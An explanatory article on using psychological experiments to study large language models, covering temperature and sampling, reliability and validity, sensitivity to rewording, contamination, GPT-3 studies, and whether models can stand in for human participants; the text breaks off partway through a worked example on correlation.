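# Psychological experiments on large language models and the instability of their answers

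## How a language model answers, and what counts as a psychological measurement

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Most models in public use are then trained further to follow instructions, so anyone can ask one a question in ordinary language and get an answer. Since about 2023, researchers have given these models the experiments and questionnaires that psychologists give to people, such as stories about mistaken beliefs, moral dilemmas and personality inventories. This work is sometimes called machine psychology. Its results are hard to interpret because a model's answers can change when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning, and can stay the same when a small edit changes the meaning entirely.

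### From prompt to answer

The prompt is all the text that a model receives before it answers, including instructions, the question and any answer options. Software called a tokeniser splits this text into tokens, which may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts to the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network works only on such numbers, so replacing "(A)" with "1." changes its input even though it makes no difference to a human reader.

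From that input the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation for the token after that. Before the draw, a setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten the probabilities. With u for a token's score and τ for the temperature, the probability of token i is

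pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through an example of this in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. They use the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, whose scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5.

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
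| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Psychology*, recommend that setting, or a fixed random seed, to anyone who needs exact reproducibility. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2025) warns in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that outputs can still vary at temperature 0, because of rounding in the arithmetic and because companies update their models without notice. Temperature 0 also hides how strongly a model favours its answer. A model that gives an answer a probability of 51 per cent produces the same output as one that gives it 99 per cent, and a rewording that moves the first model from 51 to 49 per cent reverses its answer.

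Suppose a researcher gives a model this question: "Nadia puts her keys in the blue drawer and goes for a walk. While she is out, Tom moves them to the red drawer. Where will Nadia look first? (A) blue (B) red." The researcher can compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, without drawing any tokens. Alternatively, the researcher can let the model write and then find the choice in its text by eye, with a pattern-matching program or with a second model as judge.

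These two readings can disagree widely. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares them on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Gemma-7b-Instruct scored 30.2 per cent by the probability of the first token, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, and 50.8 per cent by its written answers. For Mistral-7b-Instruct-0.2 the two figures were 53.2 and 53.6, so the gap varies a great deal between models. A likely cause of the disagreement is that many models open with a phrase such as "The answer is", so the probability of "A" as the first token has little to do with the option they then choose. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token scores also depend more on the format of the prompt than written answers do. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that rigid scoring of this sort accounts for much of the reported sensitivity to rewording.

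*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) argues that a model's probabilities hold information that can be missing from its prompted answers. It uses the probabilities of whole strings of words, so the problem with the probabilities of single letters doesn't affect its argument.

How to read a model's answer depends on the kind of model. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in enormous quantities of text. It continues whatever it receives and may follow the question about Nadia with another exam question, so probabilities are the natural way to read its answer. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on instructions paired with good responses, and usually also on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. A reasoning model has been trained further still, to write out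 intermediate steps before it answers, so measuring the probability of "A" immediately after the question leaves out those steps.

With some recent reasoning models, researchers can no longer choose between reading the text of an answer and reading its token probabilities. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, users cannot switch off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, and the service rejects requests that supply the opening words of the model's answer, an old way of forcing a reply into a fixed format. Fable 5.1 also accepts only the default temperature, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for calling many companies' models through one interface. The evidence for OpenAI's GPT-5 series is weaker and comes from users' trials reported on the company's forum. A table in the thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows that reasoning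 models generally accept no sampling settings, and a user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* could not get token probabilities from the chat version of GPT-5. Anyone who studies models with these restrictions has to read their text and ask each question many times to learn how the answers are distributed. Researchers can still use both text and token probabilities with models whose weights can be downloaded.

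### What psychologists ask of a measurement

Getting an answer from a model is easy, but a psychologist also wants to know whether repeating the test would give the same result, and what that result measures.

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated under equivalent conditions. Lin distinguishes test-retest reliability, the agreement between independent runs of the same prompt with the same settings, from parallel-forms reliability, the agreement between prompts that have the same meaning but different wording. A person's answers can change between tests because of mood or fatigue, while a model's can change because of random sampling or unannounced updates.

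Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability alone is not enough. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models an established questionnaire on sexism, then asked them to write reference letters for male and female candidates. They ran similar comparisons for racism and morality. The questionnaire scores were moderately repeatable but did not correspond to the models' behavior in the practical tasks.

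Even if a model's score were perfectly steady, it would still be unclear what the score measures. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of the item "I worry about the future", which a model might well agree with. Anxiety in a person presupposes experience of time, a self that persists and a body that a threat can harm, and nobody has established that current language models have any of these. Treating the model's agreement as evidence of anxiety, and not only as a fact about its output, therefore requires further argument.

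That item belongs to a self-report test, a questionnaire in which respondents describe themselves. Hagendorff and colleagues regard such tests as doubtful for both people and models, and advise researchers to treat the scores as a property of one model under one particular prompt. They put more trust in experiments. An experimenter sets up a situation in which rival explanations predict different behaviour, then observes what the participant does instead of asking for a self-description. In their scheme, a participant with construct X (a trait or ability that nobody can observe directly) should show behaviour Y, and a participant without it should show behaviour Z.

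The question about Nadia, taken alone, fails this standard. A model that keeps track of what Nadia knows should answer "blue", but a model that simply picks the first place in the story would too, as would one whose training text contained hundreds of similar stories. The presence of a test's items or answers in the training text is called contamination. Hagendorff and colleagues complain that many studies invite it by reusing published items word for word, and they ask for new wordings, characters and actions. A control condition, which matches the original in everything except the feature that matters, helps test both alternative explanations. In the control version, Tom could text Nadia to tell her where he has put the keys. A model that keeps track of her knowledge should then answer "red", while one that picks the first place or repeats the familiar story would still answer "blue".

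A wrong answer can also mislead. Since the linguist Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, researchers have distinguished a system's competence (what it is able to do) from its performance (what it does on a given occasion). A student can pass an exam by cheating, or know the subject and fail because of nerves. Both examples come from *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), which objects that LLM researchers almost always use the distinction to discount successes rather than to excuse failures.

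Lin describes a case of each kind from a 2024 experiment by James Strachan and colleagues. The experiment tested models on faux pas, remarks that offend because the speaker did not know something. GPT-4 failed when asked whether the speaker knew, but succeeded when asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know. It had apparently drawn the right inference but did not commit to it. LLaMA2-70B passed the standard test, but a control showed that this success was misleading, because the model also attributed ignorance in stories that implied the speaker did know.

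Failures are even harder to interpret when people and models are tested under different conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people in experiments usually get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models often get only the question. It also describes a base model that could not respond in the format of a false-belief test (a test built like the question about Nadia), even though its probabilities favoured the right completion. But any failure could be attributed to performance, so the claim that a model has a hidden ability needs its own evidence, such as a change of format that brings the ability out and a control showing that the new format does not give the answer away.

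### Why two answers may differ

A language model can give different answers to two wordings of a question even when the rewording has no effect. Suppose it answers "blue" with probability 0.7 and "red" with probability 0.3 under both wordings. Single answers drawn from each will then disagree 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) uses large-scale sampling to separate the variation due to prompts, choice of model and repeated sampling. Prompts accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in originality, the choice of model for 41 per cent, and repeated sampling from one model for about 11 per cent. For fluency, repeated sampling accounted for 34 per cent and prompts for only 4. Creative tasks invite variety, so these shares will not carry over to a question with one right answer. For both kinds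 of task, a study that draws a single answer per prompt cannot separate the effect of sampling from that of wording.

The remedy is to compare distributions of answers. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's sensitivity on a prompt x as the average of D(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′)) over rewordings x′, where p(·|x) is the distribution of the model's answers to x and D measures how far apart two distributions are. It also treats whether a rewording preserves meaning as a property of the edit, not of the model. If researchers decided that a rewording preserved meaning only when the answers stayed the same, no model could fail the test. They have to decide whether the meaning is the same first, by reading the prompts themselves or by asking other people.

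Once they have done so, a model can go wrong in two opposite ways. The table gives the most frequent answer from each of two imaginary models over many draws.

| Version of the question | Right answer | Over-sensitive model | Under-sensitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: Nadia's keys go from the blue drawer to the red one while she is out. "(A) blue (B) red" | blue | blue | blue |
| Same meaning: "Nadia leaves her keys in the blue drawer and sets off on a walk. Before she is back, Tom moves them to the red one. Which drawer will she try first? (1) red (2) blue" | blue | red | blue |
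| Changed meaning: the original, plus "Tom texts Nadia to tell her where they are now" | red | red | blue |

A model is over-sensitive if it changes its answer when only the wording or format has changed, and under-sensitive if it keeps its answer when a small edit has changed the meaning. A test for one failure doesn't detect the other. If a researcher tries only harmless rewordings, an under-sensitive model will have perfect parallel-forms reliability. A model may show both failures, on different questions or on the same one.

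In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) built both kinds of test for dialogue systems and named them "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change". The same pairing appears in recent work on LLMs. For example, in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) want developers to reward models both for staying steady under noise and for adapting when an edit reverses the task.

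### Three views of the experiments

How much of this a study needs depends on its claim. Lin requires the least from studies that use a model as a tool, more from studies that describe its stable patterns of behaviour or match its answers to those of a human population, and the most from studies that claim it works by processes like those in human minds.

Researchers disagree about how far up that scale the experiments can reach. Some think well-controlled experiments can characterise a language model's behaviour, whether or not the model resembles a person. Others think models resemble people closely enough to predict how people respond, so a model can sometimes stand in for a human participant. Sceptics argue that a test made for people measures something else when a model takes it, even if its score is steady. The disagreement centres on how large the instability is, how much of it comes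 from scoring methods and from models that have since been replaced, whether people's own answers are any steadier, and what an unstable answer reveals about how a model works inside.

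## The view that experiments from psychology can characterise language models

Machine psychologists study how a language model's outputs depend on its inputs, without examining the network's internals. Much of psychology works this way. To learn how people weigh risks, an experimenter can vary the gambles they are offered, record their choices, and test a theory of those choices without knowing what any neuron does. Supporters of this view think the method also works for LLMs if researchers use good controls and don't rely on a single wording.

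### The case for studying behaviour

The main alternative is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network's weights and internal activity produce its output. Hagendorff and colleagues see value in both approaches but think studying behaviour has some practical advantages. Users encounter a model's behaviour directly, and it is often too complex to predict from current knowledge of the network's internals. Interpretability researchers usually have to simplify the model or its data, but many of the most interesting behaviours appear only in models with billions of parameters. Academics can also run behavioural experiments on closed models, whose makers do not disclose their internal workings. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* goes further and argues that methods which match a network's internal features to everyday psychological categories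 are too fragile unless researchers ground them in severe tests of behaviour.

Psychological experiments can characterise a language model even if it does not resemble a person. Zoologists run behavioural experiments on animals with very different brains from ours, and an experiment can show that a model ignores a piece of information whether or not people ignore it too. The work on Centaur, a model trained to predict human choices, depends on a much stronger assumption.

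Machine psychologists still use words such as "reasoning" and "bias". Hagendorff and colleagues defend this with a distinction from ethnography between thin descriptions, which here cover only a system's internal workings, and thick descriptions, which add psychological terms. They argue that thick descriptions can explain patterns that thin ones miss, even if no single part of the network corresponds to a psychological term, and that the same is true of mental terms and brains. They also acknowledge that the mechanisms behind such words differ between people and machines, and that the words can give the public a false idea of what a model can do.

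### GPT-3 as a participant

Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, proposed testing language models the way Oskar Pfungst tested the horse Clever Hans. Sixteen leading academics had signed a statement in 1904 that the horse could solve mathematical problems, but Pfungst showed through years of systematic tests that it was reacting to the people watching it. Binz and Schulz's study did much to start the field. They worked mainly with Davinci, the most powerful of the four GPT-3 models then available, and mostly at temperature 0. OpenAI replaced GPT-3 long ago, so the study is now of interest for its method, and its results are little evidence about current models.

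The researchers first gave GPT-3 twelve vignettes, which are short hypothetical scenarios from well-known experiments. One of them, the Linda problem, describes a woman as outspoken, bright and politically active, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller and an active feminist. The second option cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but most people choose it and so did GPT-3. In the cab problem, people tend to ignore how common each colour of taxi is when they judge which colour was in an accident. GPT-3 took this into account and came close to the correct probability.

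GPT-3 answered six of the twelve vignettes correctly, and Binz and Schulz classed all twelve answers as human-like. This classification is generous because it includes both correct answers and the mistakes people usually make. They doubted the result themselves, partly because GPT-3's training data probably included descriptions of these famous experiments. They then made small changes to some of the vignettes.

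| Vignette | GPT-3's original answer | Change | GPT-3's new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cab problem: 15% of cabs are blue and 85% green | Roughly the correct probability | Asks how likely it is that the cab was black | 20% |
| Card selection: which of A, K, 4 and 7 to turn over to test the rule "a vowel has an even number on its back" | A and 7 (correct) | Lists the cards as 4, 7, A and K | A and K |
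| Bat and ball: together they cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball | The ball costs $0.10 (a common mistake; it costs $0.05) | "The bat costs $1.00 more than the bat" | The ball costs $0.10 |
| Four pills, two of them deadly: would the man still have died without pill B? | Correct on several such questions | Replaces the pills with objects that switch a machine on | Some wrong answers, with contradictory explanations |

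Reordering the cards did not change the problem, so GPT-3 was over-sensitive when it changed its answer. It was under-sensitive in the bat problem, where it gave the same answer even though the question no longer made sense. Binz and Schulz looked for changes that would make the model fail, so the table shows that GPT-3 could fail on altered versions of problems it had solved, but not how often it would.

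They thought they could avoid these problems with longer tasks, in which a program generates each trial afresh. In the simplest one, GPT-3 chose between pairs of gambles in over 13,000 problems. They measured regret, the difference between the expected payoff of the best option and that of the chosen one. Davinci did better than chance but worse than people, and the three smaller GPT-3 models did no better than chance. They also gave GPT-3 a separate set of gambles that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had used to reveal six human biases, and it showed three of them. For example, it preferred certain outcomes to risky ones of slightly higher expected value, and its choices depended on whether the problem described gains or losses. The biases it did not show include people's tendency to reverse their attitude to risk between gains and losses.

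The next task, a two-armed bandit, resembles a series of short games with two slot machines whose payouts vary. The experimenter dictates the first four choices in each game. In some games the player sees two payouts from each machine, and in others one payout from one machine and three from the other. The player then has either one free choice or six. With six choices left, trying the less familiar machine is worthwhile because the player can use what they learn in later choices. People do this (directed exploration), and they also choose more erratically when they have more choices left (strategic random exploration).

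To look for directed exploration, Binz and Schulz fitted an equation to the first free choice in games where the player had seen one machine less often:

p(less familiar machine) = σ(w₁Δ + w₂h + w₃Δh + b)

Here Δ is the average payout so far of the less familiar machine minus that of the other, h is 1 in long games and 0 in short ones, and b is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Directed exploration would make w₂ positive. For GPT-3 it was −0.15 ± 0.27, which is no evidence of directed exploration, and the model did not choose more erratically in long games either. But GPT-3's average regret over the whole experiment was lower than people's (2.72 versus 3.24). A benchmark that recorded only the score would have ranked GPT-3 above people and would not have shown that it ignored how many choices remained.

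The two-step task distinguishes model-free from model-based learning. A player takes a spaceship to planet X or planet Y and arrives at the chosen planet with probability 0.7, or at the other with probability 0.3. The player then trades with one of two aliens there, who may hand over treasure. Suppose the ship for X goes off course to Y and the player gets treasure there. A model-free learner repeats whatever worked, so will take the ship for X again. A model-based learner uses knowledge of the routes, so will switch to the ship for Y, which is more likely to reach the planet with the treasure. People mix the two. GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice of ship after an off-course trip that yielded treasure and more likely to repeat it after an off-course trip that didn't, as model-based learning predicts.

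GPT-3 did worst on causal reasoning. The prompt gave it 20 observations of three substances, A, B and C, in wine casks, and then described how the substances affected each other. In one version, A causes both B and C, so finding B in a cask makes A, and therefore C, more likely, but adding B by hand doesn't change the probability of C. In the other version, B causes A, which causes C, so finding B and adding it should lead to the same prediction about C. GPT-3 got most of the first version right, but it made identical predictions for the second, so Binz and Schulz concluded that its earlier success was probably accidental.

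They also checked whether new wordings changed the results of three of the tasks:

- For the gambles they tried twelve prompts with different instructions, currencies and labels. GPT-3 beat chance with ten of them.
- It beat chance with all twelve prompts for the bandit task, and did better than people with eleven. Its pattern of exploration stayed much the same, except that when the story was about investment funds and the original labels stayed in place, it favoured the option it had seen more often.
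- A version of the two-step task with magic carpets and genies gave a similar pattern, though one of the two effects was no longer statistically significant.

So GPT-3's strategy on these tasks was steadier than its answers to the vignettes, though the wording still had some effect. Binz and Schulz suggest that caution with investments could be a sensible response to higher stakes. They also point out that GPT-3 had learned to imitate text by many people, and leave open whether an experimenter should count it as one participant or many.

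Some of the findings have not lasted. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports that models that write out their reasoning do more directed exploration, and that some, especially Google's Gemini, can behave much like people when the payouts stay stable. When the payouts drifted, even these models showed almost no directed exploration.

### From one study to a research programme

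Hagendorff and colleagues, who include both Binz and Schulz, divide the field into four areas.

Psychologists study heuristics and biases, the mental shortcuts people take and the errors these cause. Work led by Ishita Dasgupta, one of the group, found that LLMs, like people, reason more accurately about familiar and believable situations than about abstract ones. By 2024 several studies had found that newer models no longer made many of the human-like errors that earlier models made. The newer models may simply reason better, or they may have seen the test questions and answers in training.

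To study social interaction, researchers test whether models can infer what someone believes, and have models play games in which they cooperate or compete with each other. In the psychology of language, researchers borrow methods for studying how people process sentences. One method measures how improbable each word is according to the model. Ethan Wilcox and others used it to show that models learn long-distance links such as the one in "I know what the guest ate", where "what" stands for the thing eaten.

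LLMs can learn a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Developers choose the algorithm that trains a model, but nobody explicitly designed this ability to learn from the prompt. Researchers therefore study it by comparing a model's answers with those that various candidate learning algorithms would give.

Researchers have since been able to run experiments with images as well. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023) applied Binz and Schulz's approach to pictures, testing intuitive physics, causal reasoning and intuitive psychology. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now superseded, scored well above chance in two of these areas, but no model matched people in any of the three.

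Across all four areas, Hagendorff and colleagues prefer experiments to self-report questionnaires, whose scores they take to describe one model under one prompt. Unlike sceptics who think such questionnaires fail with models altogether, they think questionnaires can be used to describe how a model behaves under its default prompt and to measure how far other prompts can shift that behaviour.

### What a researcher can infer from behaviour

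In a book chapter from November 2026, Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, argue that psychology's methods suit LLMs because psychologists developed them to study minds without direct access to the brain. They base inference from behaviour on Bayesian reasoning, which works for any kind of system. A researcher starts with a probability for each hypothesis H, works out how probable the observed behaviour D would be if that hypothesis were true, and combines the two:

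P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / Σ P(D|H′) P(H′)

The denominator sums over all the hypotheses under consideration. Griffiths and colleagues (2024) also recommend a Bayesian approach for large, opaque networks whose training data are secret.

An invented example shows why control conditions matter in this scheme. Suppose a researcher asking the question about Nadia's keys first gives a probability of one third to each of three hypotheses: the model keeps track of what she knows, picks the first place in the story, or repeats a familiar answer. All three predict "blue", so that answer does not change the probabilities. In the control version, Tom texts Nadia. If a model that tracks her knowledge would then answer "red" 95 per cent of the time, and a model fitting either of the other two hypotheses would do so 5 per cent of the time, "red" raises the probability of tracking to 90 per cent and "blue"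 lowers it to less than 3 per cent.

That last figure holds only if nothing else could have gone wrong. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* adds auxiliary factors to the calculation, meaning anything that affects performance apart from the ability being tested. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the answer format makes even a model that tracks Nadia's knowledge answer "blue". An answer of "red" still raises the probability that the model tracks her knowledge to 85 per cent, but "blue" now lowers it only to about 18 per cent. In this example the researcher learns much less from a failure than before, but almost as much from a success.

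Psychologists can draw on decades of research into attention, motivation and memory to estimate what might interfere with a human participant's answers. They know far less about what interferes with an LLM's, and *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* argues that the weight of behavioural evidence depends on this background knowledge. The same pattern of answers may therefore justify a weaker conclusion about a model than about a person. Supporters of machine psychology can accept this and run more controls, but it weakens the argument that methods for studying people transfer directly to models.

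Yax and Palminteri address part of this problem with the idea of an LLM's "umwelt", a term from biology for the world as an animal perceives it and acts in it. A tick and a dog in the same field live in different umwelten. A text-based LLM receives a sequence of tokens and can respond only with more tokens. Yax and Palminteri think these facts should influence what researchers expect of a model before an experiment and which tasks they can meaningfully give it.

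Many classic experiments use pictures or time pressure, so researchers have to turn them into text first. Fernandez, Zhou and Krajbich (2026) avoid this step in *CogArena* by having models complete ten experiments in an ordinary web browser, with the same displays and buttons that people use online. They ran four models ten times on each experiment and found that a model could finish an experiment without reproducing the patterns of behaviour it is known for.

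### Contamination

A model's high confidence in an answer is not enough to show contamination. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) give the example of the sequence 17817817817817817 in *LogProber*. Many models will continue it with an 8, almost with certainty, though they are very unlikely to have seen this exact question.

Their method therefore measures how familiar the question is to the model, using the probability the model gave to each successive token. If the model has memorised the text, it predicts every token after the first few with near certainty, while in an unfamiliar text it continues to meet tokens it considered unlikely. The method summarises this pattern in a single number, and in their experience a value below 1 suggests contamination. They tested it on Llama 1 7B, a 2023 model, with the Cognitive Reflection Test, the source of the bat-and-ball question. The old items averaged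 −0.40, and new items published after the model's training averaged 2.64.

Yax and colleagues then contaminated the model on purpose. When they trained it to predict both the new questions and their answers, its accuracy rose and the method detected the contamination. When they trained it to predict only the answers, its accuracy also rose, but the questions still looked unfamiliar, so the method missed the contamination. Developers often use this second kind of training to teach models to follow instructions, so the method can't rule out that a model has learned the answers. It also needs token probabilities, which aren't available for some current models.

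A model might also recognise a famous experiment and act as participants are supposed to. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) discusses this for an experiment on conformity, in which about a third of people go along with a group that gives an obviously wrong answer. A model that does the same may be susceptible to social pressure, playing the part it has read about, or reproducing memorised statistics. To separate these possibilities, the study pairs each textbook experiment with a version that has the same structure but invented content. *CogGym* (2026) tests recognition directly by showing models material from 175 experiments and asking them to name the paper, its authors and its year.

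One of Binz and Schulz's arguments is that their generated tasks could not have been in the training data. That is true of the individual trials, but textbooks and papers describe the bandit and two-step tasks at length, along with how people behave in them. A current model could recognise the task from its structure even if every number in it is new, which weakens the argument.

### How to run such an experiment

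Yax and Palminteri's guidance on designing tasks covers random variation in answers, the effects of prompts, contamination and the conversion of non-text tasks into text. This guidance and the more detailed recommendations of Hagendorff and colleagues together suggest a procedure.

1. Write new items, which can share the structure of a published test, or have a program generate them. Where possible, check whether the model recognises the questions or the experiment.
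2. Give each item a matched control, and decide in advance what each hypothesis predicts for both.
3. Write many versions of each item and vary them systematically. Models tend to give extra weight to material near the end of a prompt and to prefer words that are common in their training text, so the order of the answer options should vary as well.
4. Sample repeatedly from every version, and find out whether the result depends on how the answers are scored.
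5. Test several models, including different sizes of the same one. Larger models usually do better, but on some tasks they do worse.
6. Report the exact models, dates, settings and prompts, along with any answers left out, and share the code.

More samples cannot make up for too few wordings. If a researcher uses W wordings and draws n answers to each, the variance of the average result is roughly

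σ²(wording)/W + σ²(sampling)/(Wn)

Suppose the probability of answering "blue" averages 0.7 over all reasonable wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between them. An estimate of that average from a thousand answers to one wording has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, almost all of it from the choice of wording. Collecting twenty answers to each of fifty wordings instead reduces the standard error to about 2.5 points with the same total number of answers.

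The reporting step now has a standard checklist of 14 items, *GUIDE-LLM*, presented in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026). It was developed through two rounds of voting, with 80 experts in the second, and includes only items that more than two thirds of them supported. Researchers must give the precise version of the model, since a label such as "ChatGPT" can refer to many different systems. They must also explain how they refined their prompts, which makes it harder to try many wordings and publish only the best. Questions about contamination and comparison with other models are optional because they did not get enough votes. A researcher could therefore complete all 14 required items for a study that put a single textbook vignette to a single model. The checklist was not meant to dictate study design, but it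 does make such a study easier to judge.

### A current example: ten models rate gains and losses

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, October 2026) follows many of these steps. Marks and Vollberg asked models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They tested nine instruction-tuned models in June 2026, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used earlier data from one base model. For each of the nine, they simulated 30 participants, each a separate series of requests with its own random selection and order of trials. Access to the models cost about $70 in total. They stress that the ratings are not evidence that a model feels anything.

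They presented the amounts in three ways. In single evaluation, each amount had its own prompt. In the memory condition, the model also saw its own earlier answers. In joint evaluation, it rated all the amounts in one list. To each set of ratings they fitted the curve

v(x) = βx^ρ

with separate values for gains and losses, and a minus sign for losses. The scale β is the strength of the rating at £1. If the curvature ρ is 1, the ratings rise in proportion to the money, and if it is well below 1 they soon level off.

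In single evaluation, the ratings of all nine models levelled off sharply, with ρ between 0.01 and 0.37. The classic estimate for people, based on their choices, is about 0.88. Eight of the nine models also had a larger scale for gains than for losses, while people in a similar experiment rated the two about equally strongly. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the top of the rating scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom.

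Marks and Vollberg ran all three conditions with two of the models.

| Model | Condition | β, gains | β, losses | ρ, gains | ρ, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Single | 18.4 | 15.3 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Memory | 11.0 | 12.5 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Joint | 4.6 | 5.9 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5-nano | Single | 26.7 | 23.0 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5-nano | Memory | 20.8 | 16.2 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
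| GPT-5-nano | Joint | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

By these figures, GPT-5-nano rates a £10 win about 1.4 times as highly as a £1 win when it is shown each amount alone, and more than nine times as highly when it is shown them together. The list format might explain some of that change. But the curves also moved towards a straight line in the memory condition, which kept the one-at-a-time format, so comparison between amounts probably matters too. The same straightening appeared when Marks and Vollberg replaced the gambles with rises and falls in a share price.

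The models also chose between gambles and sure amounts. People typically weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain when they choose. The models weighed losses 0.88 to 1.59 times as heavily as equal gains, so they showed little or none of this loss aversion. Their own ratings did not reliably predict their choices better than the amounts of money did.

Contamination could explain why the single ratings level off, because many texts describe that pattern in people. It is less likely to explain the stronger ratings of gains, which go against the textbook account. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may have picked up a positive slant from ordinary language, where positive emotion words are more common than negative ones. The base model showed the same asymmetry, so later training to be agreeable is unlikely to be the whole cause. However, that evidence comes from one model and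 an older version of the prompts.

The study is weaker on wording because it used two scenarios rather than a large set of paraphrases. The paper states that its confidence intervals apply only to these versions of the models under these prompts. The scoring program took the last number in each reply as the rating, but Grok 4.3 sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it. As a result, the program recorded the wrong number in 25 of 2,400 trials until a check of the stored replies found the errors.

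A sceptic could say that a model whose ratings change this much has no real valuation to measure. Marks and Vollberg reply that people's preferences also depend on whether they judge options separately or together, and they treat the change as the result. The conditions are not quite equivalent, since the model has more information in some than in others, so the shift is not simply over-sensitivity. Because of the shift, though, a single curve cannot describe how either model values money, and Marks and Vollberg warn against using such ratings to predict how people would feel.

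## The view that language models think enough like people to predict them

Other researchers are less cautious than Marks and Vollberg, and think models already match people closely enough to predict many of their responses. Some claim only that a model can predict people's average answers. Others think a model can replace some human participants, or even help explain how people think. These claims need different evidence, because a model could predict average answers well and still be a poor substitute for any individual person.

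### The case for simulated participants

Psychologists infer thoughts from what people say, write and choose. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) suggest that language models offer another indirect way to study thought. Models learn from an enormous amount of human-written text, so their answers may contain information about how the people who wrote it think.

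A simulated participant is a language model that researchers question in place of a person. It can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired. Musslick (2025) compares the possible benefits with those of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures and so lets researchers try out ideas quickly. A reliable simulator would let psychologists test hypotheses faster and improve a study's design before recruiting anyone.

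Dillion and colleagues tested the idea on moral judgment, which many people thought would be especially hard for a language model. They used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI has since replaced. They showed it 16 scenarios as examples, then had it rate 464 others on a scale from very immoral to very moral. The scenarios came from five published papers and included being rude to a waiter, stealing a parking space and rescuing a person from an oncoming car. The correlation between the model's ratings and people's average ratings was 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. In the one dataset they broke down by age and gender, it stayed above 0.93 for every group. They also checked that the model had not simply memorised the scenarios.

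Dillion and colleagues had doubted that a model could do this, and they call the result "just one anecdote". They suggest that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on features that are obvious in a text, such as whether someone acted on purpose and whether there was a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions conflict. Unlike people, it did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

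Dillion and colleagues' proposal is also more cautious than their paper's title. They would use models to try out ideas and questionnaire items before a study, and as an extra check after collecting human data. They expect models to be best at estimating the average answers of Western English speakers, and they warn that most models represent people over 65 and very religious people badly. Binz and Schulz left open whether GPT-3 should count as one participant or many. Dillion and colleagues think a model can act only as one participant, because models tend to reduce the variety of human opinion to the most common view.

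### Correlation and agreement

A correlation of 0.95 does not mean that the model gave nearly the same ratings as people. If xᵢ is people's average rating of scenario i and yᵢ is the model's, the correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all scenarios. The formula measures how closely the points fit a straight line, whatever the position of that line or its upward slope. A model that doubled every human rating would have a correlation of exactly 1.

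Here is an invented example on a scale from −4 to +4.

| Action | People's average | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steals from a charity box | −3 | −4 |
| Lies on a job application | −2 | −4 |
| Jumps a queue | −1 | −2 |
| Holds a door open | 1 | 2 |
| Drives a stranger to hospital | 2 | 4 |
| Rescues a child from a fire | 3 | 4 |

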